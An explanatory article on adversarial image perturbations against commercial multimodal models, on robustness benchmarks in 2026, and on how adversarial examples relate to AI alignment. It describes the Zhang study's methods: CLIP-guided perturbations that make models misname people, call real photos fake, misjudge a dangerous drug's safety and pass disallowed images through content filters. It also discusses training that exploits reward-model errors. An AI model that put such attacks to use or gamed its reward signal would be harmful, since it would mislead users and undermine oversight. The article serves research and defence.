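To work out the limits of such attacks, Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker who can show the person one picture and send the model a completely different one. Even this attacker can't produce every false answer. For example, if a user asks who died today, a model with access to the news won't name a famous person who is still alive, because no picture makes that an honest answer.

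Real attackers can only approximate this, because they have to work with a single picture. Zhang and colleagues did so with public image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. They used several versions of CLIP, which encodes pictures and text in the same way, so that a photograph of a cat and the words "a photo of a cat" get similar lists. A gradient search changes the picture within a fixed limit until its numbers are close to those of a chosen picture or phrase. The researchers relied on transfer to fool commercial models whose parameters they did not have. The basic technique dates from 2016, and they chose it to show how little an attacker needs.

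### Altered photographs and portraits

In one test, Zhang and colleagues took eight photographs of well-documented historical events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. They perturbed each one by up to 8/255 towards the phrase "fake news" and asked six models whether it was authentic, five times per photograph.

In another test, they used portraits of ten public figures and perturbed each portrait towards each of the other nine people, which gave 90 images. They asked four models to name the person shown. They left the GPT and Claude models out of this test because those models decline to identify people in pictures.

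| Model | Photographs called fake | Portraits: failed to name the right person | Portraits: named the intended person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (3 Pro Image Preview for photographs, 3.1 Pro for portraits) | 100% | 84.4% | 22.2% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 87.8% | 48.9% |
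| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | Not tested | Not tested |

The photograph results are hard to interpret. Each percentage comes from 40 answers about only eight pictures, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the models called the unaltered photographs fake. They print one answer that the moon-landing picture "appears altered / synthetic", which is partly true because they had altered it. In a separate test, three models compared a portrait with its perturbed copy and identified the copy by its visible noise. Some of the "fake" answers may therefore be responses to the noise rather than to the phrase "fake news". A control could settle this, such as adding the same perturbation upside down, as Elsayed and colleagues did in their experiments on people.

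The portraits are better evidence, because noise alone might stop a model from recognising someone but would hardly make it name one particular other person. Grok named the chosen person for 49 of the 90 images and Gemini for 20. Hiding a person's identity was still much easier than replacing it with a chosen one.

The researchers also showed the models pictures of a $50 watch and a $440 Casio G-Shock and asked which to buy. Every model recommended the Casio. After the researchers perturbed the picture of the cheaper watch towards a Rolex, every model recommended the cheaper watch. Similar perturbations got many disallowed images past the content filters of commercial systems.

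### Does this answer the objection?

The study shows that these attacks can work on commercial systems, but not how often they would work on an arbitrary picture, because Zhang and colleagues chose the starting pictures and targets by hand. They call their success rates lower bounds because a real attacker could test many versions in private and publish only one that worked. That is reasonable for a patient attacker who can choose which pictures to use, but someone who had to alter one particular photograph might succeed less often than these rates suggest.

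The attack's success depended heavily on the size of the perturbation. When the researchers reduced the budget for the portraits from 8/255 to 4/255, the models almost never named the intended person. Pictures with prominent writing needed a budget of 32/255, because the models could often read the text. One such picture showed a box of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The researchers perturbed the picture so that models would mistake the drug for a supplement for pregnant women, and five of the six models they tested on it answered every time that the product was safe to take during pregnancy.

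Long answers can also expose an attack. The researchers perturbed a picture of worn-out, unbranded shoes towards Nike Air Jordans. Grok recommended the shoes but mentioned their "Air Jordan styling", which an attentive buyer might find odd. The researchers suggest having models explain the basis for their answers, but an attacker who controls the question can get around this by asking for a one-sentence reply.

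Zhang and colleagues write that imperceptibility makes the harm possible, but they also admit that their perturbations are "not fully imperceptible". In tests by Zhao and colleagues, people looking for changes of up to 8/255 could sometimes detect them. The attack needs only a picture that most users don't question, which is closer to what Gilmer and colleagues call a non-suspicious input than to an indistinguishable one. So Gilmer and colleagues' claim that no realistic attack strictly requires an invisible change may still be true.

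Their argument that attackers have easier options is weaker here, though. A dishonest seller can lie in the product description, and anyone can forge a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. But unlike these cruder methods, a small perturbation can make the real chatbot give the attacker's answer in public, where other users can see that it is genuine.

The size of the threat in practice is less clear. Zhang and colleagues describe no case in which a real attacker has done this, and the makers of all six models have since released newer ones. The group reported its findings to xAI, which makes Grok, in February 2026 and received no response.

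### How robust are the best networks in 2026?

If researchers could make networks robust, it would matter less whether attackers have a practical use for adversarial examples. In July 2026, Bunzel compared 186 defended networks from RobustBench, a public list of networks scored with AutoAttack. The table shows the most robust network on each of the four tests. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes.

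| Test and budget | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on clean images | Best ordinary classifier on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

On ImageNet, the best defended network gets about 21 percent of clean pictures wrong, and about 38 percent wrong when an attacker can change each value by four grey levels. Its accuracy on clean pictures is 12 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. Some of that difference comes from network design. The 30 defended ImageNet networks are on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean pictures than ordinary networks of the same design.

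Progress in making networks robust has slowed. At the end of 2020, RobustBench listed a robust accuracy of 44.04 percent for the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had published in 2017, and 65.87 percent for the best network, a gain of almost 22 points in about three years. The next four years added only about nine more, and the newest network in Bunzel's survey dates from 2024. If Bartoldson and colleagues are right that the CIFAR-10 test has a ceiling near 90 percent, about 15 points remain. Alex Robey, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Communications of the ACM that there had been no significant breakthroughs in the previous five years.

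Many published defences were weaker than they first appeared. The 2020 RobustBench list includes four with robust accuracy of 1.35 percent or less, two of them from major conferences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed thirteen defences from leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The inventors of those defences had tried to design attacks against their own work, but had not tried hard enough.

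Standard tests such as AutoAttack have made scores more reliable, but *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that the scores still depend heavily on an attack's settings and code details. They also depend on the choice of norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points for ten CIFAR-10 networks when it considers the worst case over several norms. A network can do well on the standard test and still be much easier to fool with another kind of small change.

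Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call small perturbations a "toy" problem and say that even this remains largely unsolved. They expect less progress on language models, where researchers find it harder to agree on what counts as a successful attack. Automatic search usually finds stronger attacks on image models than people do, but they write that the best attacks on language models still often come from people. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

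### Good behaviour on inputs nobody has checked

Alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, resembles the problem of adversarial examples in how systems are tested. Developers can check a system's behaviour on only a tiny share of its possible inputs, and good results on those don't guarantee good behaviour on the rest. OpenAI wrote that defending against adversarial examples is difficult partly because a network has to produce good outputs for every possible input, although it normally receives very few of them.

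Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "warmup problem" for alignment. With images, researchers know the right answer for nearly all the inputs they test, and they can limit how much an attacker may change each image. Yet after more than a decade of work, networks fail on about a quarter of small CIFAR-10 pictures under such attacks. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that making a system follow human values across all possible text and images may be even harder.

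*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a forum post from before the ETH Zurich study, describes a more direct connection. Many plans for aligning a powerful system use a second network to judge its behaviour. For example, a reward model learns from human ratings to score a system's answers, and training adjusts the system to get higher scores. If the reward model wrongly gives a bad answer a high score, training encourages that answer. Training can therefore end up searching for the reward model's errors, much as an attacker searches for a classifier's. Gilmer and colleagues likewise describe adversarial examples as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

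Nobody has to intend an attack in this situation. The forum post rates the risk as high for training with a reward model and low to medium for training a system to imitate human examples, where the system gains less by fooling a judge. These ratings are the authors' estimates, not measurements.

Making systems more capable may not make them robust. The post's main evidence for this is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat it, using less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97 percent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. KataGo should have been hard to exploit, because it looks ahead through possible moves and had learned by playing against an adversary. But Go is a narrow game, and the post acknowledges that more general systems might turn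 out to be robust.

The analogy with language models is weakest when there is no agreed right answer. A slightly perturbed picture of a cat should still be labeled a cat, so a computer can count a network's mistakes. Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" has no formal definition, and that even people may not be able to tell whether instructions for something dangerous would work. The input also has no natural limit. Changes to a picture are kept small because a large change could change the correct answer, but there are some answers a language model should never give, whatever the prompt. Methods that rely on keeping inputs close to a known example therefore can't simply be applied to language models.

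Solving the problem of small perturbations may also teach researchers little about the larger problem. Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped that a solution would help with other kinds of attack. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best methods trained networks directly for the small-perturbation test and did not seem to help elsewhere. In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues found that even networks with good robust accuracy did not sort unfamiliar pictures the way people do.

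Adversarial examples also leave out the part of alignment that concerns goals. In the attacks by Zhang and colleagues, the model's goal is to help, and it fails because it has the wrong information about the picture. A system could process every picture correctly and still use what it learns for a purpose its designers never wanted, and better robust accuracy would not correct that.

In another respect, image tests may be stricter than alignment requires, because they count every wrong label as a failure, even one that could do no harm. By the forum post's standard, robustness would be solved if nobody could exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if they could sometimes trick it into a bad trade. The post expresses most interest in alignment methods that still work when some of the networks involved can be fooled, because few researchers have studied them and progress seems plausible.
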